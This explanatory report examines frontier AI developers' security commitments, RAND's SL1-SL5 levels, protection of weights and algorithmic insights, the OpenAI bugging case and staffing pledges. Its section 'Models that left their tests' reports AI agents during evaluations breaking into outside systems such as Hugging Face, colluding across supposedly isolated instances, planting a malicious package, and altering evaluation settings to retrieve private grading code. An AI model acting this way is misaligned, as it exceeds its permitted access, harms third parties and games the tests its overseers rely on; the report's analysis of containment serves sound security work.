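# Security commitments by frontier AI developers: what they would require and how to make them credible

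## What must a frontier AI developer protect, and from whom?

A frontier AI developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta, that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Its security means protecting its valuable assets from theft and tampering. Now that models act as agents on real computers, security also means keeping the models inside the systems where the company builds and tests them. A security commitment is a public promise about these protections. Such promises became common in 2023, when Anthropic and OpenAI each published a safety framework, a policy on which protections the company will apply once its models reach given capabilities.

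Outsiders have a stake in these promises because they would share the damage. When an ordinary software company loses its source code, the company bears most of the harm. But *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, argued that the risks from future models may become a matter of national security. If so, one security team's idiosyncratic view of the threat could affect people far beyond its employer.

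### What there is to steal

The most valuable thing to protect is the model weights, the numbers learned in training that determine what a model does. Apart from computers, a thief who copies them needs only the model's architecture, the structure that the numbers fit into, and may be able to work that out from the weights. RAND singled out the weights because they combine the results of everything expensive about building a model, including the data, the computing and the developer's accumulated techniques. Reported training costs were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while the 2024 estimate for running a finished model was under half a cent per thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words. Prices and models have changed since then, but theft is attractive because using a model costs so much less than making one.

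Unlike a stolen document, a stolen model can do work for as long as the thief has machines to run it on. When customers use a model through the developer's own service, the developer can block requests, watch for misuse and close accounts, but it can do none of this to a thief with a private copy. The model may still refuse dangerous requests because the developer trained it to, but someone who can change the weights can train it to stop refusing. The developer can't patch a copy on someone else's machines, switch it off or even find out how many copies exist. RAND noted that by early 2024 this kind of leak had already happened once, or arguably twice, to models that were then among the best in the world, citing incidents involving Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in early 2024.

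Algorithmic insights, meaning know-how about building and training models, are harder to guard than weights. They exist in code, documents, conversations and people's heads. A frontier model's weights run to terabytes, so a bulk transfer is at least conspicuous, and most employees can do their jobs by querying the model without being able to copy it. An architecture contains far less information, and many researchers and engineers need to know it. Any of them can memorize it and leave, which is one reason RAND limited its study to weights.

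Code can be nearly as exposed. *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (AsiaOne, 2026) cited five people who said that OpenAI stored most of its code in one shared repository. Anyone with access could read the details of projects they weren't involved in. The repository's complexity may once have deterred some attackers, but an AI agent can now search it. OpenAI responded that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared one contains no model weights.

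It's not obvious whether losing the weights or the insights would be worse. Stolen weights give a thief one finished model, which newer models will overtake. The insights are unusable without computers and data, but a thief who has both can go on building models. The weights are surely more valuable to a criminal, but the insights might be more valuable to a state with its own AI industry, and a promise that covers only weights would leave that state a lot to steal.

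AI developers now also have discoveries to protect. On 2 December 2026, the US National Security Agency warned that recent undisclosed discoveries at leading AI companies pose a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). An adversary who obtained those results could in theory read large amounts of data that its owners believe is safe.

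Developers must also protect the computers on which they train and test their models. An intruder who controls these computers can copy the weights or do something less noticeable, for example alter the training so that the finished model misbehaves in circumstances the intruder chooses. A new model also takes its first actions on these computers, before anyone knows much about what it will do.

### Who might try

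The possible attackers run from amateurs to intelligence agencies, and a defence that frustrates an amateur may not slow an agency down at all. RAND therefore defined five security levels by the strongest attacker that a developer could probably withstand:

- SL1: amateurs.
- SL2: professional hackers who are opportunistic, making a moderate effort or not aiming at this company in particular.
- SL3: cybercrime syndicates, and insiders.
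- SL4: the standard operations of the most capable hacking institutions, which in practice means leading states.
- SL5: the operations to which those same states give top priority.

Each level has its own list of protective measures. RAND based the scale on expert judgement. It interviewed 32 people, including 14 senior staff of frontier AI companies and six government specialists in information security, and roughly averaged expert opinions to estimate which attackers could carry out which attacks. The classes of attacker are thresholds along a continuum, so a company just below a level may still be able to stop some attackers in that class. The study covers only the theft, copying or mimicry of weights, so a high level does not assure that a company's research plans are safe.

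Insiders are hard to place on any such scale. An insider threat is the risk that someone with legitimate access steals, leaks or sabotages. An employee is already past most of the defences, and a state that can't break in can try to recruit one, so an attacker at the SL3 level may have a sponsor at the SL5 level. Companies have begun to take this seriously. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have done such hiring, and cites the head of the intelligence firm Strider, who thinks that foreign spies target big technology companies "in the same way" as they target countries.

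### The recorder in the conference room

An arrest in October 2026 showed how hard it can be to tell what kind of insider a company has caught. On 30 September, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder, hidden in toilet paper, plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. The company determined that it had been there since about 28 September. On 9 October the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi national who had worked at OpenAI as an engineer since July 2025. According to the complaint, as described in the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), executives often discussed proprietary research, product plans and dealings with government in the room, and Alfozan had no authority to attend those discussions. Forlini (2026), in *Lawyer of arrested OpenAI engineer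 says allegations are 'wholly out of character'*, reported that a routine sweep had found the device and that OpenAI dismissed Alfozan on the day of the arrest.

The charge is narrower than much of the commentary on it. Prosecutors charged Alfozan with a single count of using or endeavouring to use "an electronic, mechanical, or other device to intercept oral communications". He pleaded not guilty on 6 November. *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives the maximum penalty as five years in prison and a $250,000 fine, citing the Wall Street Journal. His lawyer, William Pernik, pointed out in October that the law is "a general federal recording statute" and that the charge is not for sharing trade secrets. Alfozan is not charged with acting as a foreign agent either. A defence motion in November said that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence for either theory, according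 to CNBC, quoted in Slashdot's *Saudi National Charged In OpenAI Bugging To Be Released* (2026).

Prosecutors have nonetheless relied heavily on Saudi connections in arguing that Alfozan would flee. They told the court that a Saudi military official had booked and paid for the one-way journey on which Alfozan's wife and son left the country the day after his arrest (Ortutay and Marcelo, *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room*, Associated Press, 2026). The defence replied that the official is a relative by marriage. According to a court filing that AsiaOne described, Alfozan had also used an internal AI tool to find out which OpenAI officials were likely to meet Saudi ministers.

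Judge Alex Tse refused to release him on 19 October, but on 24 November allowed his release on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," Tse said, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*.

The episode may have done harm even if no spying was involved. In October neither the FBI nor OpenAI had found evidence of a leak. By late November prosecutors said that they had found hundreds of audio files on Alfozan's personal computer, including dozens of recordings made at OpenAI during September, many of them touching on what may be trade secrets. They also say that he uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential ones (Moon 2026, *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*). These are allegations, and they don't establish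 whom the material was for, if anyone. But if the dates are right, the recording had gone on for weeks before the sweep, although the device that OpenAI found had been in place for only about two days. The recordings exposed conversations rather than model weights, and conversation is about the hardest form of algorithmic insight to protect.

### Models that left their tests

Containment means keeping a model that is being tested or used internally from reaching systems it is not meant to reach. The concern became real in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026), by the independent evaluator METR, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been in contact with one another and that about 700 of them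 joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the evaluation was scored. OpenAI reported that on 19 July five agents ran commands on its research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *AI #195*, November 2026).

Anthropic, Meta and Google have reported incidents similar to OpenAI's. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One of them put a malicious package into a public software repository. Meta confirmed that one of its models had entered another company's systems during a test, as CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026). Google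 confirmed similar behavior by its Gemini model, and The Indian Express put the number of companies hacked at three in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026).

An unintended connection between a test machine and the internet is an ordinary security failure however the model behaves, and so a matter for security teams. An outside attacker could in principle use the same connection to get in. Anthropic's own review, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), gives some support to treating the incidents as a problem of model behaviour as well. It found that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, so a better-behaved model might have stopped.

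OpenAI's case also resembles the insider problem, because its five agents began inside the company's systems and took grading code that the company meant to keep from them, much as a disloyal employee might. A more capable model with a similar opening might be able to reach weights, including its own. Hugging Face was affected by OpenAI's evaluation without having agreed to it, so a developer that promises this kind of security is making a commitment to outsiders as well as to its investors.

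### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews place both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. The rating came from two unnamed people familiar with the matter, according to Faisal. Brianna Rosen, who used to work at the White House on the National Security Council and has examined how the two developers protect themselves, said on the record that the two "are not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, thought that the labs "could do a lot more" and that the government should make them, according to Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*.

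A company at SL3 can expect to keep out criminal syndicates, but it can't reliably keep out skilled hackers who work for a government such as China, the one Rosen named. If Rosen is right that neither company has fully reached SL3, even some of the criminals and insiders SL3 should stop might succeed.

The report has weak points. Anthropic objects that RAND made its assessments without access to Anthropic's internal systems, which means RAND could have missed protections as well as holes, and Reuters could not verify the story. But Anthropic had already conceded much of the substance. In an August risk report, it judged that its protection of Claude Opus 4 and stronger models was not good enough. It treated two kinds of attacker as "out of scope" for its current safeguards: sophisticated insiders, and states using new chains of zero-days (flaws that a software's makers don't yet know about).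 It added that no frontier developer meets that bar. A company has little reason to invent such a weakness, so the admission is better evidence than the anonymous rating.

The case against OpenAI relies more heavily on Rosen and the two unnamed people. A month earlier, OpenAI spokesperson Elana Widmann had told reporters that the company invests heavily in protection against insiders, cybercriminals and nation-states, AsiaOne reported. That may well be true, but the reviews assessed which attackers would fail, not how much effort went into stopping them.

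### The four parts of a commitment

Arguments about security promises often go wrong because a promise can concern any of four things. One is a result. For example, a developer might promise that its weights will have SL4 protection by a stated date, meaning that a leading state's standard operation would probably fail to steal them.

A developer can promise staff, money and a willingness to go slower. In August, an OpenAI executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to work on security infrastructure, according to one of AsiaOne's sources. That is a real sacrifice for a company competing to move quickly, but it doesn't show what the engineers achieved.

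Authority here means the power to decide what happens when security and speed conflict. A developer could promise that its chief information security officer can delay any cybersecurity test until someone has checked that the test machines cannot reach the internet. This rule would cause little delay on most days, and its value depends on whether the officer can still use it when a release is due.

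The remaining part is evidence that lets an outsider check the rest. Anthropic's dispute with the reviewers stems from a lack of such evidence. Anthropic says RAND did not see its internal systems, and outsiders cannot tell how much seeing them would have changed the rating. A promise to open those systems to an auditor the company does not control, and to publish the security level the auditor finds, would give both sides evidence to argue from.

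## What would each level of security require a company to do?

RAND's scale comes with a list of protective measures for each level. A company that promises "SL4 by 2028" can use the SL4 list to work out what it would have to build and what equipment it would have to order.

To choose the security measures for each level, RAND first collected 38 ways of getting at model weights, from guessing passwords to a military takeover of the building. It found that attackers had already used the vast majority of them on real targets. Experts then scored each method from 1 to 5 for each of the five classes of attacker that define the levels. A score of 1 meant that a single attempt on an average technology company had at most a 20 percent chance of bringing the attacker closer to the weights, while a 5 meant the chance was more than 80 percent. As a rule, RAND assigned a measure to the lowest level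 whose attackers scored above 1 on the attack it counters, though it also adjusted the lists after further rounds with the experts.

Bribing an employee, for example, scored 1 for the two weakest classes of attacker and 4 for criminal syndicates, so defences against it belong at SL3. Training an agent to apply for a job at the company scored 1 for everyone below leading states, so judging by that score alone, a company could leave defences against it until SL4. The cut-off is a little lenient towards the defender, because an attack with a 20 percent chance of success per attempt has about a two-in-three chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts.

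Each level includes the requirements of the levels below it. SL1 is the ordinary security of a competent office, with decent passwords, antivirus software and regular updates, and it stops few deliberate attackers.

### SL2: doing the basics everywhere

At SL2, the company keeps its model weights on servers, not laptops. It encrypts them and holds the keys in a separate management system. Employees can access the weights only through the internal network and with a physical security key, and the company records every interaction in a log that nobody can edit. The security team reviews new suppliers and tests staff with fake phishing emails. An accredited outside firm tries to break in before the company treats the system as secure.

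None of these measures is unusual. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends much the same in its *Issue Brief* on foundational practices. It also recommends requiring two or more administrators to cooperate on any security-critical task, which RAND doesn't include until SL3. SL2 is difficult because a company has to apply the measures without exceptions, since one forgotten server can make the rest ineffective. SL2 also doesn't cover insiders, although RAND considers them one of the biggest risks to a company at this level.

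### SL3: assuming that the attacker is already inside

From SL3 upwards, RAND tells companies to assume that attackers have access or knowledge they shouldn't have. An attacker may work at the company, or may have studied the system for longer than the people who built it.

At this level, the company keeps weights in a few central places, on machines used for nothing else. It checks the background of every employee and rescreens those with access to the weights every six months. Any supplier whose staff or code could reach sensitive material must have security as good as the company's own. Guards patrol the premises about once an hour, and someone searches for hidden devices about once a month. The outside testers now get a large budget, the system's design and code, and an employee's login, so they can find out what a disloyal employee could do.

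RAND also calls for two independent layers of defence, each able to hold even if the other fails completely. If testers break one layer, the company must count that as a failure of the whole system, even if the other layer stops them.

SL3 would quickly affect researchers' work. Popular tools for debugging models and studying their internals give the user full access to the weights, which SL3 does not allow on an ordinary machine. The company would have to rebuild the tools or move the work into an isolated room.

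### SL4: trusting hardware instead of software

Leading states have stocks of zero-days, so at SL4 RAND no longer relies on any software to protect the weights at critical points and requires hardware protection instead.

The company stores its weights in a physically separate installation with a few narrow connections to the outside. RAND suspected that no standard cloud service could provide this. Each connection runs through a specialised chip that can't execute arbitrary programs. While the model is running, its weights stay inside a protected area of the processor, a technique called confidential computing. The experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the right next step, but it was not ready for production use in 2024.

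RAND bases its vetting of people with direct access to the weights on the US military's programme for deciding who is reliable enough to work with nuclear weapons. The company also vets its investors, because an investor can press it into a partnership that gives a hostile state legitimate access. It approves each program before it can run on a sensitive device. RAND thought popular machine-learning software would probably fail a strict review because it depends on so much other code. The company's security testers need experience against foreign intelligence services. The company also plants software among the weights that constantly tries to copy itself to the internet, to check that it can't. The number of independent security layers rises to four.

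Companies have already adopted a few of these measures. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, points out that Anthropic allows only approved programs to run, as SL4 requires, and limits how much data can leave its systems. However, Anthropic sets that limit in the network, whereas SL4 requires it in the hardware. An intruder who takes over the network's controls might lift a limit set there, but could not make a thin cable carry more data by hacking it.

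### SL5: beyond what anyone could build

Under SL5, a company keeps the system extremely isolated, protects it with eight independent layers of security, and trusts no single person. Multiple armed guards protect the site. Nobody works on the system alone, and staff inspect every device about once a week for drill holes, swapped cables and planted bugs. The company writes its own software or gets it from an extremely reliable source, such as the national security community. If the system breaks down, the company leaves it down rather than connect an outside device to repair it.

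RAND concluded in 2024 that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible". RAND left out measures that would need new science, but several that it included did not exist as products.

### Who can copy the weights?

The differences between levels are easiest to see in one measure, the limit on who can read or copy the weights.

At SL2, the whole relevant development team has access to the weights. A researcher may copy them to another server if the same protections apply there and the company finds any copies that break the rules.

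At SL3, even authorised people can no longer read the weights directly from an ordinary machine. They can use functions that the security team has certified as hard to abuse. The team has to be careful about what it certifies, because someone could copy the whole model by repeatedly running a function that returns a single weight. Up to 100 people can run their own code in an environment that restricts how much data comes out. Up to 50 can work freely with the weights in an isolated room that no storage device may enter or leave. Only 20 can make full copies, and each copy needs approval from several people, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer.

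The restriction on output works because models are so large. In one of RAND's examples, each researcher has a quota of one gigabyte a month, so a researcher who used the whole quota to steal a one-terabyte model would need 83 years. But a thief may not need to copy the full terabyte, because compressed weights still work fairly well and part of a model may be enough to be dangerous. RAND therefore advises companies to assume that the useful size is a tenth of the actual size or less, which reduces the time to about eight years. RAND also suggests giving quotas to 50 people. If all of them collude, or an attacker takes over all their accounts, the theft takes two months. RAND's other example, a total output of less than 1 percent of the weights per year, is far stricter for a model of this size. The 50 quotas add up to 1 percent a year only for a model of about 60 terabytes, so a company that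 adopts RAND's figures has to redo the calculation for its own models.

At SL4, the limit covers all data leaving the protected installation, and hardware enforces it. RAND suggests a limit of 5 percent of the size of the weights per year. For a one-terabyte model, that is 50 gigabytes a year, or roughly 260 words of plain text a second from the entire installation. A research team could work within that limit, but a service with millions of customers could not, unless it ran many separate installations, each with its own limit. The experts argued heatedly about this measure. Some thought it extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought it ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. They may have had different uses in mind.

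SL5 allows two designs. In one, the weights stay on a completely isolated network. Several people must approve anything that leaves it, and no more than 50 gigabytes may leave in a month. In the other, the weights sit in a sealed device that can run the model but cannot output the weights. RAND thought the second design far more robust, but knew of no working example.

The experts also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless that number falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. The number matters less if better interfaces let people use a model without being able to extract it.

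### A standard for SL5

Two years after RAND's report, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first draft of what a company would have to build to reach SL5. They belong to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort whose contributors include OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer. The standard is meant to defend against an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, years to work and up to $1 billion.

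The draft's design is a network with no connection to the outside world. It contains "Weight Enclaves", sealed areas that hold the weights and run only code that the company has tested and signed in advance. Nobody can experiment interactively inside an enclave. A physical limit on outgoing data prevents even an undetected thief from getting a whole model out in any useful time. If the company needs to move more data than the limit allows, someone carries it out on encrypted storage. This might make it impossible to train one model across several sites, which the draft lists as an open question.

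The draft also treats a misbehaving model as a kind of insider threat, but leaves measures designed for that threat to a later version. Isolation would help in the meantime, since Anthropic's test models could not have broken into outside systems without an internet connection.

The SL5 standard is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls. An overlay keeps the wording of the existing controls, fills in details they leave open and adds guidance. For example, one control requires double-door entrances at locations the organisation chooses, and the SL5 overlay sets those locations as every entrance and exit of the secure zone. Companies that already follow the catalogue can see what SL5 would add. NIST, the government's standards institute, is developing its own AI overlays.

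The web edition of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), updated in June, contains 43 controls in ten families. These are a fraction of what SL5 would require. Thiergart and colleagues started with the measures that need the longest preparation so that companies could reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

The buildings are one reason preparation takes so long. The secure zones follow the rules for rooms where US intelligence agencies handle secrets. Walls, floor and ceiling must form a continuous barrier, windows are allowed only where a safety code requires them, and shielding must block radio signals that could reveal what the machines are doing. As far as possible, this shielding has to be designed into the building from the start.

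Chips take even more planning. The draft requires AI chips that can protect the weights even when an attacker controls the computer around them. A chipmaker must design in this protection before manufacturing begins, so a company cannot wait until the chips are on sale to ask for it. According to Thiergart and colleagues, Nvidia's Blackwell chips fall short because their memory protection depends on a separate processor whose manufacturer does not claim it can withstand physical attack.

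Staffing also takes time, because a company needs many vetted people before it can operate a secure zone. The standard sorts every job into one of five sensitivity levels. Only people cleared for the highest level can enter a secure zone without an escort, and two of them must be present at all times.

The task force wants companies to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. Only a company that has already put up the building, bought the right chips and vetted the staff could do that. On the present course, companies probably won't be ready in time. The Institute for Security and Technology, which hosts the project, judges it likely in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that AI will be automating AI research before anyone reaches SL5. In *Security*, a talk in May 2025, Thiergart (2025) estimated that the effort was "probably about three years late".

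A company can therefore keep a promise to reach SL5 "when needed" only if it starts the work years earlier. If a dangerous capability arrives before the building is finished, the company will have to keep the model under weaker protection or shelve it until then. A company that intends to avoid both outcomes should already be able to name a site and show security requirements in its chip contracts.

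It is also unclear which models SL5 could cover. The draft is mainly for a company that is close to fully automated AI research, uses its most valuable models internally, and opens no part of the network to the public. Thiergart's talk left open whether a company could keep running a model for users at SL5. For now, a promise of SL5 is most believable for models that the company does not sell.

### Secrets that fit in a conversation

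A company could do all of this for its weights and still lose the knowledge that produced them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to RAND's first report, sets out a parallel five-level scale for protecting this knowledge and lists 44 ways to steal it. According to the follow-up, better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a thief who gained two years' worth of insights could reach the same performance with an eighth of the computing.

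The strongest defences for weights don't work for insights. A limit on outgoing data may delay the theft of a terabyte of weights for years, but it won't stop an idea that fits in a few lines of code from getting out. A company also can't seal its insights in an enclave, because researchers need them for their work. The study's experts rated human and organisational routes, such as a careless remark at a conference, as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs. By contrast, RAND's earlier panel gave amateurs the lowest score for getting at weights through bribery.

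The main defence is compartmentalisation, dividing people, documents and systems so that few employees know the whole of anything important. At the third level, the company would formally classify its data and split up its network. At the fourth and fifth, it might also restrict where its researchers travel and whom they talk to. Thiergart thinks that the extreme compartmentalisation typical of US government programmes would reduce AI companies' productivity too much. If so, companies in a close race are unlikely to adopt the highest levels by choice.

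The two scales also make a promise of "SL4" ambiguous. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a company that protects its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2, which might be reasonable if it thinks thieves mostly want the weights. Outsiders who heard only "level 4" would wrongly assume that it covered the insights too.

OpenAI's practice of keeping most of its code in one shared repository might well pass at SL1, where RAND lets a company assign access by broad roles such as "engineering", but it fits poorly with the insight scale, where compartments get stricter from the second level up. The five people cited by AsiaOne said OpenAI has also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub, a code-hosting service, and Slack, a workplace chat service. They said that staff had complained to top executives and the board, in some cases before ChatGPT's release in late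 2022, and that some came away thinking management cared more about keeping up with competitors.

The complaint was about know-how, so OpenAI's assurance that the shared repository holds no weights doesn't address it. The company's statement that the repository also lacks critical details of its models is more relevant, and one of the five sources agreed that OpenAI has restricted access to sensitive work. OpenAI keeps such work in separate repositories, the kind of compartment that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend. How well this addresses the complaint depends on what remains in the shared repository. Many minor details could be valuable together, and a thief with an AI agent no longer needs much patience to combine them.

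### What a company can't do alone

Some of the higher levels are out of reach for any private company, however much it spends, partly because companies lack information about the attacks they would face. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. A company that plans from the public record will therefore prepare for a weaker attacker than the one it faces, and only governments can supply the missing information.

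A company can't vet its staff as thoroughly as a government can. Thiergart and colleagues base their background form on the one the US government uses for security clearances, but a company can check the answers only against sources that private parties may lawfully use, which exclude intelligence agencies' files. Their draft also lists California and Illinois among the places where the law may limit how closely an employer can monitor its staff. They call their scheme the strongest feasible private approximation of a clearance, but leave open whether it is strong enough.

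States can also extort employees by threatening their families with arrest or worse, which RAND includes in its list of attacks. Under SL5, the company provides bodyguards for senior officials and for people who handle sensitive material, but it can do little for relatives who live under the government making the threats.

The NSA certifies some network encryption devices to a higher standard than the one in the SL5 draft, but only the government and its contractors can buy those devices. The draft lets a company's own chief security officer certify its buildings, but raises the question of whether this gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation.

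Neuberger wants government to make the companies improve, but government could also supply some of what they lack. The SL5 standard suggests classified contracts, shared information and new legal authority for vetting. Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director at the NSA, contributed to the standard, though contributors don't necessarily endorse all of it. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, a RAND researcher who worked on both of its reports, calls for a national programme covering hardware, software, personnel and facilities. Thiergart suggests offering companies cheaper power or exemptions from building rules if they reach a given level, and having the intelligence agencies test their defences.

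Government may not be able to simply extend its existing clearance system to AI companies. Thiergart considers US clearances too slow for the industry, and says that a very high proportion of its technical staff are not US citizens, some of whom their companies could not replace. A rule that only cleared citizens may touch the weights might protect a model from spies but exclude many of the people who can improve it. Thiergart would rather create new checks that foreign staff can pass, though nobody has shown that such checks would catch a well-prepared agent.

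### Can a list of measures prove security?

A company could follow any of these lists and still be breached, because an attacker needs only one route that the list leaves out. RAND largely accepts this. It assumes that states have methods nobody outside has heard of, and it warns that strength in one area does not make up for a gap in another. A company with excellent encryption and guards could still lose its model through a less secure copy that someone forgot to delete. A fixed list can also do harm if the security team works through it instead of thinking about the company's own weak points. RAND says that its benchmarks are "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime".

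A security level is defined by which attackers would probably fail, and its list of measures is only an estimate of the minimum needed to stop them. The lists are therefore more useful for showing that a company falls short of a level than for proving that it has reached one. If a company lacks half the SL3 measures and has nothing comparable in their place, its claim to be at SL3 is probably false. If it has all of them, the claim is worth testing, and the benchmarks include tests for this.

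Tests are less informative at the higher security levels. A good test team with an employee's login can imitate a disloyal engineer quite well, but no test team has a billion dollars and a decade of secret preparation, as the strongest attackers might. This may be why RAND defines SL5 as security that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop such attackers. The experts largely agreed about what SL1 and SL2 require but disagreed about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures were already enough against anyone, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation. Even if it has completed every item, a company that announces SL5 makes a far less certain claim than one that announces SL2.

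## How much staff, money and speed would security take?

Nobody can fully test whether a company's security would withstand an attack by a leading state, so outsiders may look instead at how much staff and money the company devotes to security. This effort is easier to measure than security itself, but a large effort can still fail. The few figures that AI companies have given are also loose enough that companies could easily inflate them through what they choose to count.

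### What a company can promise to spend

A company can commit staff, money, computing power or its engineers' time to security, or accept that its models will come out later. Some protections need computing power. For example, Anthropic's current safety framework, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), includes a plan to log all critical development work and use AI to search the logs for security threats, including disloyal insiders.

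| Resource | What outsiders can see | How a company could keep the promise only on paper |
|---|---|---|
| Headcount | A rough count, from job adverts and staff profiles | Relabel people who already look after servers and logins |
| Budget | Little, because published accounts rarely show security separately | Count equipment it would have bought anyway |
| Computing power | Almost nothing | Supply old chips, or promise a share of a total it never defines |
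| Engineers' time | What the company or its staff choose to disclose | Move people for a month, or move those it can best spare |
| Delay | Release dates, but not the reasons for them | Blame security for a delay with another cause |

A budget is especially easy to inflate. A company could count the full cost of a new data centre as security spending because it has better locks than the old one. Headcount is harder to fake on a large scale, because several hundred employees would know that their security jobs weren't real.

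Delaying a release is probably the best evidence of a company's priorities, because a company in a race badly wants to move quickly. But outsiders can't tell a real delay from a convenient one without knowing the original release date, which companies usually keep secret. Promises to accept delay also tend to be weakly worded. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies and found that most use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for steps as serious as pausing development.

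### Anthropic's 5 to 10 percent

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic expected to need about 5 to 10 percent of its staff working on security or "security-adjacent" tasks to meet its ASL-3 security standard. ASLs, or AI Safety Levels, are Anthropic's own grades of protection and are separate from RAND's security levels.

For a company of 5,000 people, that means 250 to 500 people. If each costs $500,000 a year in pay and overheads, which is only a guess, the total is $125 million to $250 million a year, before any equipment.

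"Security-adjacent" could cover a lot of people. Suppose the company has 150 security specialists, or 3 percent of its staff. If it also counts 100 engineers who maintain its servers and login systems, it reaches 5 percent without hiring anyone. Some of those engineers may do essential security work, so counting them isn't necessarily dishonest, but an outsider would need to see their job descriptions to know which ones do. The percentage also changes as the rest of the company grows or shrinks. A team of 300 is 6 percent of 5,000 employees but less than 4 percent of 8,000.

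Anthropic described its range as an expectation rather than a promise, and may already have been within it. In May 2024, a year before version 2.2 took effect, the company said that around 8 percent of its employees were working in security-adjacent areas and that it expected the share to grow.

The 5 to 10 percent staffing figure was also for a limited standard. Anthropic designed ASL-3 to stop criminals, corporate spies and state programmes that attack widely without singling anyone out. It did not cover sophisticated insiders or states that specifically target Anthropic, and neither did the safeguards in the company's August 2026 risk report. Stopping those attackers would surely take more people, but the figure can't be used to estimate how many.

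Anthropic rewrote its framework in February 2026, and there is no longer a staffing figure in the body of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) or in the main sections of version 3.4. In an appendix to the rewrite, Anthropic explained that it had found specific lists of required controls "overly rigid" for future levels of capability. New attacks can make a list of controls obsolete, so the complaint is reasonable for controls, but a staffing range as wide as 5 to 10 percent was hardly rigid. Under the current version, a designated member of staff oversees "the allocation of sufficient resources", and Anthropic decides what is sufficient.

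Anthropic now puts its concrete security plans in a separate *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, which it describes as public goals and "not hard commitments". One goal was to launch "moonshot" research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers. According to the roadmap, Anthropic completed that goal on 2 April 2026 by choosing two projects and starting work on them. A company can meet a goal like this with very few people. Anthropic then replaced it with more detailed goals for the projects themselves, which are harder to meet just by starting work.

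The company's promise to accept delay has also changed. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Anthropic originally pledged in 2023 to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 2.2 of the policy kept a similar pledge. If Anthropic could not protect a model to the ASL-3 security standard, even with temporary measures, it would delete the model's weights and pause the training of any model at least as capable until the standard was in place.

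Under its current policy, Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. In other cases, it says it would "strongly consider" pausing. How much Anthropic has agreed to slow down therefore depends partly on its judgement of its rivals, which outsiders can't easily check.

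### A quarter of OpenAI's production engineers

The number of engineers OpenAI transferred in August 2026 is harder to estimate, because a quarter of its production engineers would be 10 people if it had 40 and 200 if it had 800. AsiaOne identified the executive who moved them as Thibault Sottiaux, who oversees product development and had recently taken charge of securing the company's internal systems.

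Moving existing engineers is faster than hiring because they already know the systems and can start immediately. They may lack the skills of a specialist who has spent years studying foreign intelligence services, but fixing many ordinary weaknesses doesn't require one. OpenAI's transfer was an internal decision that became public through an unnamed source, and the company could reverse it without breaking any promise. To make it a commitment, OpenAI would have to say how many engineers it moved and for how long.

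### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

The AI industry's best-documented promise of resources was for alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend. A security budget could go wrong in the same ways.

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by its co-founder Ilya Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. In *Introducing Superalignment*, the company promised to dedicate 20 percent of "the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over four years. "Compute" means computing power, chiefly time on the specialised chips that train and run AI models.

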